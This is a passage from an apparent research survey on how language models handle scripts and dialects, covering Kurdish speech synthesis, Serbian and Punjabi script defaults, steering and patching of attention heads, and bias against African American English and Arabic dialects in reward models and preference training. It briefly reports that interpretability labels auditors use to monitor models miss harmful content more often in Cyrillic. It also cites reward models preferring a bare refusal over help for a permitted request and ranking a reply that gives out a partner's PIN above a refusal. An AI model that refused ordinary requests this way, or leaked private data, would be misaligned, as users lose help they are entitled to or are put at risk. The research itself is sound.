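A speech project that Asadpour examined shows how such decisions accumulate. In 2026 a research team released three computer voices that read Central Kurdish aloud, along with 35 hours of recordings from three speakers. In a listening test with 88 participants, the voices scored between 4.01 and 4.08 out of 5 for closeness to human speech. Asadpour checked the published code, data and documentation against the team's paper, but did not assess the sound.

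The recordings already cover a narrow range of usage. Two of the speakers narrated audiobooks and the third, a professional dubber, read prepared sentences, so the voices were not trained on any casual conversation. A speech recognition program drafted the transcripts and people corrected them. A normalizer then changed every word-initial *r* to *ř*, with no exception for loanwords or for speakers who pronounce it differently.

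Next, a converter turned the spelling into symbols for sounds. Sorani script marks most vowels but leaves out a short *i*, so the converter's rules have to insert it. According to the research behind the converter, writers of Kurdish have disagreed for decades about this vowel and two letters, among other points. Where a word has several possible pronunciations, the converter keeps only the first. The voice model trains only on the converter's output, so no prompt can recover the pronunciations left out.

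The team converted Kurdish into sound symbols to fit the vocabulary of an existing model, which other developers had trained on Chinese and English. Eleven hours of Kurdish per voice would not have been enough to train a model from scratch. The existing model's vocabulary of 2,545 symbols includes Chinese syllables and Korean, Greek and Thai characters, but nothing specific to Kurdish. Even after conversion, two of the converter's output letters, *ḧ* and *ẍ*, are missing from it. The alternative was to add Kurdish letters and continue the original training, which needs more data and computing power. Asadpour accepts the decision as reasonable under the circumstances but wants the team to record it as a decision.

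The team's measure of intelligibility is unlikely to reveal these choices. The team ran each voice's speech through a recognition program and counted the errors, but the same program had drafted the training transcripts. If a voice always resolves an ambiguous vowel the way the program does, the score will not show a problem. Outsiders also cannot easily fix such problems, because the audiobooks' writers and narrators gave permission under a license that forbids sharing modified versions. A developer who corrected a vowel for another region could not publish the corrected voice.

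Asadpour expects listeners from other regions to find some words slightly off, which is likely but untested. The release does not specify which variety of Central Kurdish the speakers or the listeners use. Adding that information and the converter's settings would take almost no effort. The same team is also building speech recognition resources for several Kurdish dialects, so indifference to dialects does not explain the narrow range of these voices. Each step had a sensible motive but moved the output closer to one written standard.

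### Tokens and defaults

Language models can usually represent any character, but their tokenizers split some scripts into smaller pieces than others. Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, has single tokens for the characters of Devanagari, the script that most Hindi writers use. Gurgurov and colleagues note that newer tokenizers such as Llama 3's break these characters into smaller pieces that correspond to bytes. A model needs more steps to produce a sentence split into many pieces, so the sentence tends to cost more and take longer.

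All of this affects which script a model uses by default. Shim and colleagues measured this default in Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech-to-text model. Spoken Serbian sounds the same whether it is written in Latin or Cyrillic, so a recording gives no clue about script. They compared Whisper's transcripts with correct versions in each alphabet, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With no further instruction, the large-v3 version scored 0.93 against the Latin text and 0.18 against the Cyrillic. These scores measure similarity, not the percentage of transcripts in each script, but they indicate a strong Latin default. The medium-sized version scored 0.63 and 0.44, which suggests that it switched between the two scripts.

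Users can try to override a default script, with varying success. When the researchers gave large-v3 a short Cyrillic prompt meaning "This is a Serbian sentence", its score against the Cyrillic text rose to 0.82. The same prompt raised the smallest version's score only from 0.10 to 0.12. Directly changing the model's internal activity worked better, raising the score to 0.54 for the smallest version and 0.93 for large-v3. Developers can also build in the choice of script. Omnilingual ASR, a 2025 speech recognition system, includes the script in the label that specifies the output language.

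Defaults differ between products too. Karne notes that Google Translate returns Serbian in Cyrillic. Someone who uses it alongside Whisper may get Latin transcripts and Cyrillic translations without having chosen either script.

### Switching scripts inside a model

Gurgurov and colleagues looked for the parts of a language model that determine its output script. They studied four open chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Aya Expanse 8B and 32B. They worked mainly with Hindi and Arabic, which people also write informally in Latin letters.

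A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens shows which token would come out if processing stopped at a given layer. Gurgurov and colleagues applied it while models converted words from one non-Latin script to another. When Llama 2 converted the Malayalam word for "tiger" into Devanagari, for example, pieces of the word in Latin letters (*ka*, *adu*, *va*) appeared in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari characters did. The pattern recurred across models and target scripts. It is evidence that Latin forms are present along the way, but it does not prove that the model needs them to reach the answer.

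The next experiment tried to control which script the models wrote in. The researchers took 900 sentences, each in its usual script and in Latin letters, and recorded the models' activations, the numbers computed at each layer. They averaged the activations for each script and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference back at every layer while a model was writing, a technique known as *steering*. In one test, a model was asked in Devanagari how to manage time better, and it answered in Hindi written in Latin letters, beginning *Aapke samay prabandhan kaushal*. Moderate steering switched the script most of the time in both directions and largely preserved the meaning.

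To find which parts of a model determine the script, the researchers tested its attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier parts of a text to the current position. They used a method called *patching*. For each head, they ran the model on a sentence in Devanagari and saved the head's output, then ran the model on the same sentence in Latin letters, replacing the head's output with the saved one. If this made Devanagari characters more likely, the head evidently helped to determine the script.

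In the smaller Llama 3.1, which has 1,024 heads, five in the later layers stood out. The researchers then had the model answer 70 new prompts in Latin letters while they patched all five heads at every token, and every reply came out in Devanagari. When they patched the heads only at the first token, 36 percent of replies did, which shows that the heads keep influencing the script as the reply goes on. Patching only the top three heads, or five chosen at random, had no effect. Heads identified using Hindi or Arabic could also switch the script in most of the other languages tested, including Russian, Greek and Japanese.

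Switching replies from Devanagari to Latin was harder. Patching the same five heads in that direction switched 77 percent of replies when the patch was sustained and 4 percent when it was applied at the first token. Latin output seemed to come from weak contributions across the model rather than from a small group of heads. When the researchers silenced the ten most important heads, 20 percent of replies to Devanagari prompts came out in Latin letters, while no Latin reply changed to Devanagari. Steering was also uneven. A direction calculated from Hindi and Arabic turned Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and Chinese-character output into Latin letters. The reverse direction didn't lead to any single script, and sometimes moved Polish into Cyrillic, Indonesian into Thai script and French into Arabic script.

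Gurgurov and colleagues conclude that Latin is the script these models fall back on. The evidence for an asymmetry is good because three separate methods support it. "Fall back" may be too strong, since 80 percent of the replies stayed in Devanagari even with the ten heads silenced. The main experiments cover only two model families, both from 2024, and the exact heads differ between models. The researchers did not test Serbian, whose Latin form has a settled spelling and a large body of formal writing, unlike Hindi in Latin letters. Some preference for Latin is unsurprising in models trained largely on English and other Latin-script languages. Developers with access to a model's internals could use steering to enforce a user's choice, but someone must first choose the script.

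### How much the script matters to performance

A model can write both scripts of a language and still work better in one. Karne examined this in Serbian with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations into thousands of *features*. Some features respond to recognizable topics or meanings. If two sentences activate mostly the same features, the model is probably processing them similarly. Karne measured this overlap by dividing the number of features that both sentences activate by the number that at least one activates, so 1 means complete overlap.

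Across five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 models, the same Serbian sentence written in Latin and in Cyrillic had an average feature overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated sentences in the two scripts. Rewording a sentence in the same language and script gave an overlap of about 0.54, so rewording changed the features slightly more than switching scripts did. Overlap between scripts rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. The study used only 30 sentences and their variants, but *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) repeated the comparison with 300 sentences on the largest model and found an overlap of 0.73. The two studies used different autoencoder settings, so the higher figure does not show an improvement.

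The larger study also found a problem that these averages do not show. Researchers use language models to give features short labels such as "violent content", and auditors may rely on these labels to monitor a model. Karne selected features that responded to a sentence in both English and Russian and whose labels described its content. These features missed the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as they missed reworded English, and they missed it in Cyrillic up to 1.35 times as often as in Latin. The fourfold figure is an upper bound because of how Karne chose the features, but this does not affect the comparison between the two scripts. An auditor who relied on such a feature could therefore miss harmful content more often in Cyrillic than in Latin.

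Singh and colleagues tested whether ten models answer questions correctly in Punjabi. They showed each model an image with a multiple-choice question, for example about a landmark or a festival, and asked the question separately in each script. Their main results come from 375 questions.

| Model | Gurmukhi | Shahmukhi | Latin letters | Correct in all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.9% | 88.5% | 92.3% | 85.6% |
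| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 86.7% | 86.9% | 78.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.5% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 77.1% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 62.1% | 45.9% | 60.3% | 27.5% |
| Average of ten models | 76.3% | 68.6% | 74.1% | 53.8% |

The gap between Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi scores was statistically significant for eight of the ten models and widest for Llama, at 16 percentage points. Seeing the image raised scores but did not close the gap. GPT-4o gained 16.8 points in both scripts, so its gap stayed the same. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones probably score higher overall, but they may still score unequally across scripts.

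Part of the gap may reflect vocabulary, although the test was meant to isolate script. In a question about which festival a bonfire is connected with, the Gurmukhi version uses *sanbandhit* for "connected", a word of Sanskrit origin, while the Shahmukhi version uses *muta'alliq*, which comes from Arabic. The distinction hardly matters to users, because the vocabulary and the script tend to come together, but a developer who wants to close the gap needs to know which is causing it.

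The script of a question can also change what a model focuses on. Singh and colleagues report that when they asked GPT-4o about a picture of a festival, it focused on Sikh features of the scene if the question was in Gurmukhi and on Islamic features if it was in Shahmukhi. This is one example, and a model's stated reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but it suggests that the model had learned the scripts' religious associations. A Sikh user might welcome that, but a Pakistani student asking about a Sikh festival in Shahmukhi could get a worse answer.

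The Norwegian results are more mixed. *NorEval* compared 19 open models, and most did better in Bokmål than in Nynorsk on common-sense, elementary knowledge and truthfulness questions. On the common-sense questions, models without chat training scored between 41.2 and 61 in Bokmål and between 32.6 and 51.6 in Nynorsk. There was no such advantage for Bokmål on idioms or on quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK.

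Gaps like these may distort the evidence about what people want. If a chatbot gives better answers in one script, its users have a reason to type in that script even if they prefer another. A developer who later counts their messages could wrongly conclude that they prefer the script they type in.

### When automatic conversion is enough

Serbian is easy to offer in both scripts because a program can convert a finished text. It is safest to produce Cyrillic first, since words like *injekcija* cause trouble only when converting from Latin. The program must leave web addresses, computer code and some foreign names unchanged, but these exceptions are manageable. Developers can also convert their training data to train a model on equal amounts of both scripts. They must still decide which script to show first, though a setting that remembers the user's choice would mostly solve this.

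Converting text to the other alphabet does not fix awkward phrasing. For the larger of the two Serbian studies, a language model wrote paraphrases, which native speakers checked for meaning and naturalness. They accepted 96 percent of the English paraphrases without changes but only 71 percent of the Serbian ones. Most corrections involved just one to three words. The Serbian checkers also agreed with each other less often than the English checkers did.

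Converting between the two written standards of Norwegian is closer to translation. "Give a brief summary of the following text" is *Gi et kortfattet sammendrag av følgende tekst* in Bokmål and *Gje eit kortfatta samandrag av følgande tekst* in Nynorsk. The standards also differ in pronouns, noun endings, verb forms and vocabulary, so replacing letters is not enough. *NorEval* paid a linguistics student to adapt its prompts. Punjabi is between Serbian and Norwegian in this respect. A program can replace Gurmukhi letters with Shahmukhi ones, but the result may still contain words such as *sanbandhit* that a reader in Lahore would not expect.

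Kurdish combines several of these difficulties. *Challenges in Kurdish Text Processing* (2012) explains that Sorani and Kurmanji form words differently, and that their alphabets reflect different sound systems and don't map one-to-one. Converting Kurmanji into Arabic script doesn't turn it into Sorani. Converting Sorani from Arabic script to Latin letters requires adding the short vowel that Sorani writers leave out, and its placement is disputed. The converter in *Transliterating Kurdish texts in Latin into Persian-Arabic script* (2021) handles Kurmanji and Sorani, but its developers had not yet tested it on Zazaki and Hawrami, which have special letters of their own.

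Converting between scripts is still useful within a single variety of Kurdish. Speakers of Kurmanji in Turkey and Iraq could read the same reply in different alphabets, if the spelling rules suit both groups. A language menu with one entry for "Kurdish" doesn't allow this. Users would have to choose the variety and the script separately, and someone would still have to decide which spelling rules the converter applies.

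## How dialect prestige enters preference training

People seldom admit to looking down on a dialect, so sociolinguists often measure attitudes indirectly. In a *matched-guise* test, listeners hear the same content in two varieties and rate how intelligent or polite each speaker sounds, without knowing that one person made both recordings. If the ratings differ, the variety is the likely reason. Labov's New York test similarly compared each woman's "cawfee" sentence with a neutral sentence she had also read.

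The method also works on language models, with written text in place of recordings. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models tweets in African American English (AAE) and Standard American English (SAE) and measured which traits the models tended to associate with the writers. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. The models linked AAE writers with more negative traits, such as being lazy or dirty, although the prompts neither mentioned race nor named a dialect. Researchers call this *covert* bias, and use *overt* bias for what appears when the prompt names the dialect or the group. Using larger models or training on human feedback did little to reduce the covert bias and sometimes made it worse, especially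 in predictions about employment and crime.

Those models are now several generations old, but the result about human feedback led later researchers to investigate whether preference training merely fails to correct a prejudice that a model learned earlier or adds a new one.

### Reward models and African American English

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models, which score replies during training. They started from RewardBench, a public collection of requests that each come with a better and a worse reply. After removing the programming questions, they had 1,843 items, nearly all in standard English. They then converted the requests and both replies into AAE, using ten rules that changed the grammar and ten that changed spellings to reflect pronunciation. Three AAE speakers had checked samples of the grammar rules' output.

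A reward model gets an item right if it gives the better reply the higher score. In Standard American English, the 17 models got between 70 and 89 percent of items right. All of them did worse in African American English, by four percentage points on average and seven at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

Some of the errors concerned safety. When a user requested the PIN of a partner's iPhone in SAE, a reward model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that supplied a PIN, but it reversed the order for the AAE version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Another model made the opposite mistake on a question about where to have a sick dog put down. In SAE, it scored a reply that offered sympathy and suggested talking to a vet above a bare refusal to help, but in AAE it scored the refusal higher.

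It is hard to tell from the four-point figure how users are affected. A chat model in training writes almost everything in SAE, so the reward model's accuracy in ranking two SAE replies to an AAE request matters most. Mire and colleagues converted the replies along with the requests, so their test does not isolate that case.

Their other tests compared the scores for the same text in the two varieties, regardless of which reply was better. The table gives the gap as Cohen's *d*, which divides the average difference by how much the differences vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Positive numbers mean the SAE version scored higher.

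| Texts compared | Lowest and highest *d* among 17 models | Models that scored SAE significantly higher |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-converted replies | 0.44 to 1.03 | 17 |
| Human-written texts, with no request | −0.65 to 0.34 | 6 |
| Rule-converted replies to an SAE request | 0.39 to 0.96 | 17 |
| Rule-converted replies to an AAE request | 0.34 to 0.85 | 17 |

Every model favored SAE on text converted by rules, often strongly. On 2,365 human-written pairs, mostly AAE tweets that people had rewritten in SAE, six models favored SAE, nine favored AAE and two showed no significant difference.

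The reward models may have been penalizing odd text rather than AAE as such. In an earlier evaluation on social media posts, AAE-speaking linguistics students rated the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. A long, chatbot-style answer converted by the same rules probably reads even less naturally. But the human-written test also has a serious weakness, because the tweets were not replies to anything. Mire and colleagues had to score them with an empty request, which reward models rarely or never see in training, so the scores may not mean much. A convincing test would use replies that AAE speakers wrote to real requests, and Mire and colleagues call for someone to collect them.

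The last two rows of the table help show whether a model learns to answer people in their own variety. If reward models scored replies higher for matching the user's variety, the advantage of SAE replies should shrink or reverse when the request is in AAE. It shrank a little for most models and reversed for none. A chat model trained on such scores would learn to answer AAE requests in SAE. The comparison uses rule-converted text throughout, so unnatural wording may again explain part of the gap, but it cannot easily explain why the variety of the request made so little difference.

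### A preference that changes with the topic

More recent reward models behave less consistently. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) tested ten of them, from three developers and with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 reasoning problems, each in an SAE and an AAE version. Yang paired both versions with the same correct answer and subtracted the AAE score from the SAE score. If a reward model responded only to content, the difference would average zero.

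Which dialect the reward models favored depended on the subject. Averaged over all ten models, algorithm problems scored 0.43 higher in Standard American English (SAE), while logic problems scored 0.08 higher and planning problems 0.14 higher in African American English (AAE). Mathematics showed no significant difference. Each model favored SAE on some topics and AAE on others, but the differences were small, with *d* never above 0.25. They also depended on the starting model. A reward model built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B favored SAE by 0.41, while one from the same developer built on the chat version favored AAE by 0.19.

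These results do not contradict those of Mire and colleagues, because Yang changed the dialect of the question and kept the reply fixed, while Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the reply. Preference training mostly compares replies to the same request, so a bonus or penalty that applies to every reply to an AAE question cancels out. The question's dialect would do harm if it changed how the replies rank against each other, which Yang's score differences do not measure.

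Yang also tested single words and word pieces. Each test paired the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" with a one-token reply that appeared only in the AAE texts, such as *wanna* or *lil*, or only in the SAE texts, such as *Calculate* or *regardless*. The AAE tokens scored higher by 0.55 on average. When Yang repeated the comparison with tokens from other dialects, the dialect tokens again scored higher on average.

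The two lists differ in meaning as well as dialect, so the result does not show that reward models favor AAE. *Calculate* is a poor answer to a question about the greatest thing ever in any dialect. But the result does rule out a simple account of the bias, in which a reward model marks down a reply because it contains words from a list of penalized words. A word can score well by itself but lower the score of a reply that explains an algorithm, where most of the model's training examples were formal prose, much as people enjoy *wanna* in a song but correct it in a report. Checking words one at a time could therefore falsely reassure an auditor, who has to score whole replies on several topics.

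### Ten models, stage by stage

Reward models are used in only one step of training, so their scores do not show how the final chat model behaves. Kou and colleagues (the source of the theater-ticket example) therefore followed ten *lineages*, each a series of released versions of one model. Nine were OLMo and Tülu models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the tenth was Zephyr. The developers of all ten had released a version after each stage of training, so the researchers could trace a change between consecutive versions to a single stage.

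The researchers wrote 287 requests and rendered each in SAE and six other varieties: British and Australian English, AAE, Singlish (the everyday English of Singapore), Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English. They also made an informal and a formal version in standard English. To measure how far replies moved toward the user, they counted the places in a text where a feature of the variety could occur and worked out the share where it did. They call this share the *density*, and they define a *convergence ratio* from it:

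convergence ratio = (density in replies to AAE requests − density in replies to SAE requests) ÷ (density in AAE requests − density in SAE requests)

Suppose AAE requests use AAE features in half of the possible places and SAE requests use them in none. If replies to the AAE requests use those features in 5 percent of possible places and replies to the SAE requests use them in none, the ratio is 0.1. A ratio of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do. Words that a reply repeats from the request do not count, so quoting "keep dragging me" back to the user does not raise the ratio. For spelling and some varieties, where a reply may have few places for a feature to appear, the researchers counted features per hundred words instead.

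The ratio for AAE covers only five features, including *ain't*, *y'all* and multiple negation. It excludes the missing *-s* in *keep* because the software used to detect it wrongly flagged standard text too often.

The results for OLMo-2-7B are typical:

| Version of OLMo-2-7B | Informal register | British spelling | Singlish | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, in chat format | 0.413 | 0.174 | 0.055 | 0.017 |
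| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| After direct preference optimization (DPO) | 0.009 | 0.058 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.007 | 0.060 | 0.002 | 0.000 |

Training made the replies more standard for everybody, including British users and people who write casually. The DPO stage lowered convergence to informal writing in all ten lineages and to British spelling in nine. Only convergence to formal writing survived well, with a ratio of 0.141 after DPO. The OLMo-2-7B base model matched little of the AAE in these requests, but the requests had been converted to AAE by rules, as in the earlier studies. With AAE tweets written by people, the base model's ratio in the same format was 0.150, and it fell to 0.009 after DPO, so training may remove more than the table suggests. The base model's ratio depends heavily on the prompt,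 though. When the prompt presented the exchange as a transcript between a user and an assistant, the base model hardly matched the AAE tweets.

The models could still produce AAE. When told to reply in the user's variety, OLMo-2-7B after DPO used AAE features at 57 percent of the rate found in real AAE text, compared with 1 percent by default. This rate does not measure whether the replies sounded natural. A vaguer instruction to match the user's style had almost no effect on AAE but nearly doubled the convergence to British spelling, from 0.058 to 0.104.

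Kou and colleagues also sent 100 of the requests to five deployed chatbots in October 2026, though not to the companies' strongest models. None had a ratio above 0.009 for AAE, while their ratios for British spelling ranged from 0.089 to 0.207. Nigerian Pidgin has little prestige, yet its ratios ranged from 0.116 for GPT-5.3 to 0.502 for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, so low prestige does not force a model to answer in standard English. Perhaps Pidgin differs enough from standard English that these chatbots treat it as a separate language and reply in it.

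### What an update favors

Two models that answer everyone in SAE may still have learned different things during training. Kou and colleagues tried to detect such differences with a second measurement. They took pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in SAE, such as "your sister, who keep dragging you" and "your sister, who keeps dragging you". They measured how much a stage of training changed the likelihood of each reply by subtracting its log probability before the stage from its log probability after, then dividing by the number of tokens.

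DPO works as if it had a reward model that scores each reply in proportion to this log-ratio. A reply that is more likely after training than it was under the starting model is therefore one that training rewarded. Mire and colleagues used this fact to include DPO-trained chat models among their 17 models.

Training might make all dialect text less likely, whichever dialect the user writes in, so Kou and colleagues subtract that general effect. In an invented example, when the request is in AAE, a DPO stage raises the log-probability of the standard reply by 0.05 per token and that of the AAE reply by 0.01, a relative change of −0.04 for the AAE reply. When the same request is in SAE, the increases are 0.05 and 0.03, a relative change of −0.02. The *matching bonus* is the first relative change minus the second, or −0.02. A negative bonus means that training pushed the model away from AAE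 more strongly when the user wrote in AAE.

The measured AAE bonus for OLMo-2-7B averaged −0.018 per token, which over a 100-token reply changes the relative likelihood of the two replies by a factor of about six. The AAE bonus was negative in nine of the ten lineages, and the Singlish bonus in six. Nine lineages showed no detectable penalty for British and Australian spelling. In most lineages these spellings did not gain much either, so DPO "favored" them mainly by not pushing the model away from them.

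Kou and colleagues then compared the two spelling varieties with AAE and Singlish. They adjusted for the length of each reply and for how likely it had been before DPO, because some updates raise the probability of all unlikely replies. With the adjustment, the spelling varieties were ahead in all ten lineages, by an average of 0.020 per token. Without it, they were ahead in nine and behind in the largest OLMo-2 model.

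The "all ten" result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers added this comparison after registering their plans. The preregistered statistical model gave an effect in the expected direction in nine lineages, but the effect was clearly above zero in only two. That model had little power with only four varieties to compare, so its result is not a refutation. The later comparison is best read as a promising pattern to test on new varieties.

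### Was the preference there before?

Annotators are unlikely to have caused much of the pattern by rejecting AAE replies directly. Kou and colleagues searched the public preference data behind OLMo-2 and Tülu 3 and found that annotators had few chances to do so. Their software flagged under 1 percent of the requests as containing AAE or Singlish grammar, and many of those flags were false alarms. On the flagged AAE requests, the chosen and rejected replies had the same density of AAE features 87 percent of the time, with no significant difference overall. A general preference for polished, edited prose could produce the same pattern even if no annotator saw a reply in dialect.

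The timing also points to stages before preference training. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the gap in convergence between prestigious and stigmatized ways of writing would grow most during preference training. The gap shrank in every lineage, because convergence to the prestigious ones started higher and fell more. In all seven lineages with a public base model, the larger drop came during supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuning updates also favored British and Australian spelling over AAE and Singlish, more strongly than DPO did in two OLMo-2 models.

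Even the base models seemed to follow an order of prestige, but the reported correlations show only that the two varieties with distinctive spelling came out above the other four. Kou and colleagues had ranked the six varieties in advance from studies of people's attitudes, with British English first, Australian second and the other four tied for last. They reported a rank correlation between prestige and convergence of 0.778 for the base version of OLMo-2-7B and 0.845 after DPO. With four varieties tied, 0.845 is the highest possible value, and swapping British and Australian English lowers it to 0.778.

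Spelling and grammar are different kinds of cue. Writing *colour* for *color* adds one letter, follows a published dictionary and leaves the sentence structure unchanged, while *ain't* or a double negative changes the sentence itself. A model might therefore pick up the user's spelling more readily than the user's grammar even if AAE carried no stigma. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate prestige from the type of feature. As a partial check, they point to Singlish particles, which are words rather than grammatical endings. The bonus for these particles had the opposite sign from the bonus for British spelling in seven of ten lineages. But a particle such as *lah* also differs from a spelling in many ways. A cleaner test would vary prestige and feature type separately, for example by comparing prestigious grammar (British *the team are winning*) with stigmatized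 spelling (*dat* for *that*).

Yang's measurements of base models suggest a more mundane route for prestige. Nine base models predicted AAE versions of the reasoning problems less well than SAE versions. The average gap was 0.56 nats per token, so the probability they gave the actual next token was about 1.75 times as high in SAE as in AAE. Yang also examined the *gradient*, the change that training on a text would make to a model's internal numbers. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, the gradients for the AAE and SAE versions of the same problem had a similarity of only 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated SAE problems. Deleting 15 percent of the characters from an SAE problem had about the same effect as converting it into AAE. The unrelated problems probably owed some of their similarity to a shared exam-like style, but the comparison still suggests that a base model treats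 AAE partly as noise.

Splitting words into different tokens does not solve the problem. Yang forced nine chat models to read text one character at a time, so common standard words lost the advantage of having their own token. The accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four.

A model could produce these figures without having learned any attitude toward AAE speakers. A prestigious variety appears more often in books, newspapers and reference works, so the model has more of it to learn from, and training then favors what the model already writes fluently. The figures would be the same if covert prejudice also contributed, so they cannot show how much each factor matters.

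### Judging two texts side by side

Hofmann and colleagues found covert prejudice in tests that showed a model one text at a time. Annotators who produce preference pairs, and the language models that now do some of this work, see two replies together. Kondapally and colleagues tested whether this difference matters. They used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE versions written by online workers, and asked three models to rate each version from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, politeness and laziness. The models rated the versions separately in one condition and saw both together in the other.

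When the models rated tweets separately, SAE tweets scored higher on positive traits and lower on negative ones, mostly by small or moderate amounts. The largest gaps were in how articulate or sophisticated a tweet was rated. For articulation, *d* ranged from 0.59 to 0.69 across the models, while for determination it stayed below 0.2. The gaps usually widened when the models rated the tweets together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect grew by 52 percent, and the number of traits with at least a medium effect rose from two thirds of them to all but determination. The gaps also widened on most traits in Llama 3.1 8B and a small GPT-4 model, but other versions of Llama did not consistently show the increase.

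When the prompt identified which tweet was in AAE, DeepSeek-V3 and the GPT-4 model showed larger gaps in side-by-side ratings. This conflicts with Hofmann and colleagues' earlier finding that models could show covert prejudice without the overt kind. In separate ratings, the label slightly reduced the bias in DeepSeek-V3 and Llama. Kondapally and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the same score. When the model rated tweets separately, half of the traits improved and several got worse. The results for side-by-side ratings were mixed.

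The side-by-side result suggests that the usual way of collecting preference labels, comparing two replies, is also the one most likely to bring out dialect bias. Nobody has yet shown this for actual preference labels. Kondapally and colleagues asked about the traits of tweets, whereas a preference labeler decides which of two replies is more useful. The tweets in each pair also differed only in dialect, which draws attention to it. Two replies to a real request usually differ in accuracy, length and tone as well, and these differences may outweigh any reaction to dialect. Researchers could check this fairly easily by having people and models label the same replies both side by side and one at a time.

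Much of this research relies on a single collection of tweets. The 2,019 tweets come from it, and Mire and colleagues, Yang, and Kou and colleagues also used it. Its compilers picked tweets that a statistical model rated as almost certain to be AAE, which probably favors the most distinctive examples. Agreement between these studies is therefore less independent than it looks, and all of them need AAE material from other settings.

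### Arabic, where the standard is nobody's home dialect

English-speaking countries offer a limited test of prestige, because many people there grow up speaking something close to the standard. Arabic is a classic case of *diglossia*, the stable use of a formal variety and everyday ones for different purposes. Arabs learn Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) at school and use it for news, books and official business, but they speak a regional dialect at home. Users expect a chatbot to write a formal letter in MSA, but they may find MSA too formal in a reply to a casual message.

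Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, cite research from 2025 showing that models often answer dialect messages in MSA, even though they may understand the dialect. This resembles the default to Standard American English, but MSA competes with dialects that nearly all Arabic speakers use, including the well educated.

The dialects also have their own order of prestige. Educated Cairenes speak the variety that most people outside Egypt know as Egyptian Arabic. Sa'idi, the country's second most widely spoken dialect, has a reputation as rural and uneducated. Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) tested how five models ranked the two in *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*. They took sentences from a collection of Sa'idi text and changed a feature, usually just one, to its Cairene equivalent. In a third version, they put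 a meaningless form in the same place, such as a future marker that no Arabic dialect uses. For each of the 134 resulting sets, they checked which version each model gave the highest probability.

Four models ranked the Cairene version first about 80 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so about half the time. They did this even though the Cairene form was usually out of place in a sentence that was otherwise Sa'idi. When the Cairene version came first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the meaningless one in around 90 percent of cases, so the models had evidently learned some Sa'idi and did not treat it as a mere error.

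In a second comparison, Eida and colleagues used full translations of the same sentences into MSA and the dialects of three Egyptian cities. Four of the five models favored MSA. The exception, NileChat, had received extra training on Egyptian text, which shows that a developer can change the ranking. Among the city dialects, though, Aswan's ranked above those of Alexandria and Cairo. Prestige alone would predict the reverse, because Aswan is in Upper Egypt, where people speak the less prestigious Sa'idi dialect. The Aswan translations may have stayed closer to MSA.

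The preference for Cairene had a modest effect on how well models answered questions. When Eida and colleagues changed one grammatical feature in multiple-choice questions, accuracy was at most 1.7 points lower in Sa'idi than in Cairene. With two or more features changed, the difference reached 3.9 points. Only Jais 2, an Arabic-English model, showed a significant gap fairly consistently. Of the questions NileChat answered correctly in Cairene, it got up to 36 percent wrong in Sa'idi. It also lost about 30 percent when the change went from Sa'idi to Cairene, so most of these errors reflect how easily the model changes its answers, whatever the dialect.

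One possible reason models default to MSA is that, because MSA dominates written Arabic, they may process every dialect through it internally and then have trouble switching back to the dialect. Gurgurov and colleagues saw a similar intermediate step with scripts, where Latin-letter forms appeared inside models before the models produced text in other alphabets. Sallouh and colleagues looked for a similar intermediate step through MSA in the internal activity of five models, using parallel sentences in MSA and 25 city dialects.

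Researchers first measured how well the varieties of Arabic separated inside the models and found that they overlapped much more than distinct languages do. Overlap alone does not show that one variety dominates. If Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) dominated, the other dialects' representations would lean toward it more than toward other varieties, and they did not. With no dominant variety, each of the 26 should attract about one twenty-sixth of the others' activity, or 0.038, and MSA stayed close to that figure in every layer. In about 30 percent of comparisons, a word's representation fitted another dialect better than its own, but it was not always the same dialect.

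Sallouh and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory. They used at most 400 sentences per variety, all about travel, and tested fairly small and old models. Other researchers have found that separating dialects from MSA inside a model during fine-tuning makes it write dialect better, so the overlap may still do some harm even if MSA does not dominate it.

If MSA does not dominate inside the model, the default to MSA must arise closer to the point where the model chooses its words. Sallouh and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including MSA's large share of the training data, preference training, and spelling. Spelling could produce the default even if the model has no preference for MSA, because most MSA words have one accepted spelling, while dialect writers improvise. For example, a model might give a dialect word a 60 percent chance and its MSA equivalent 40 percent,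 but split the 60 percent equally among three spellings. Each spelling then has a 20 percent chance, so a program that always picks the most likely option will write the MSA word.

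## What speakers say they want from a model

Chat models mostly answer African American English (AAE) in Standard American English (SAE). This is probably in part because reward models tend to score SAE replies higher, as Mire and colleagues found. Whether it is a fault depends largely on what AAE speakers want. Surveys and experiments suggest that what they want depends on what the model is doing and for whom.

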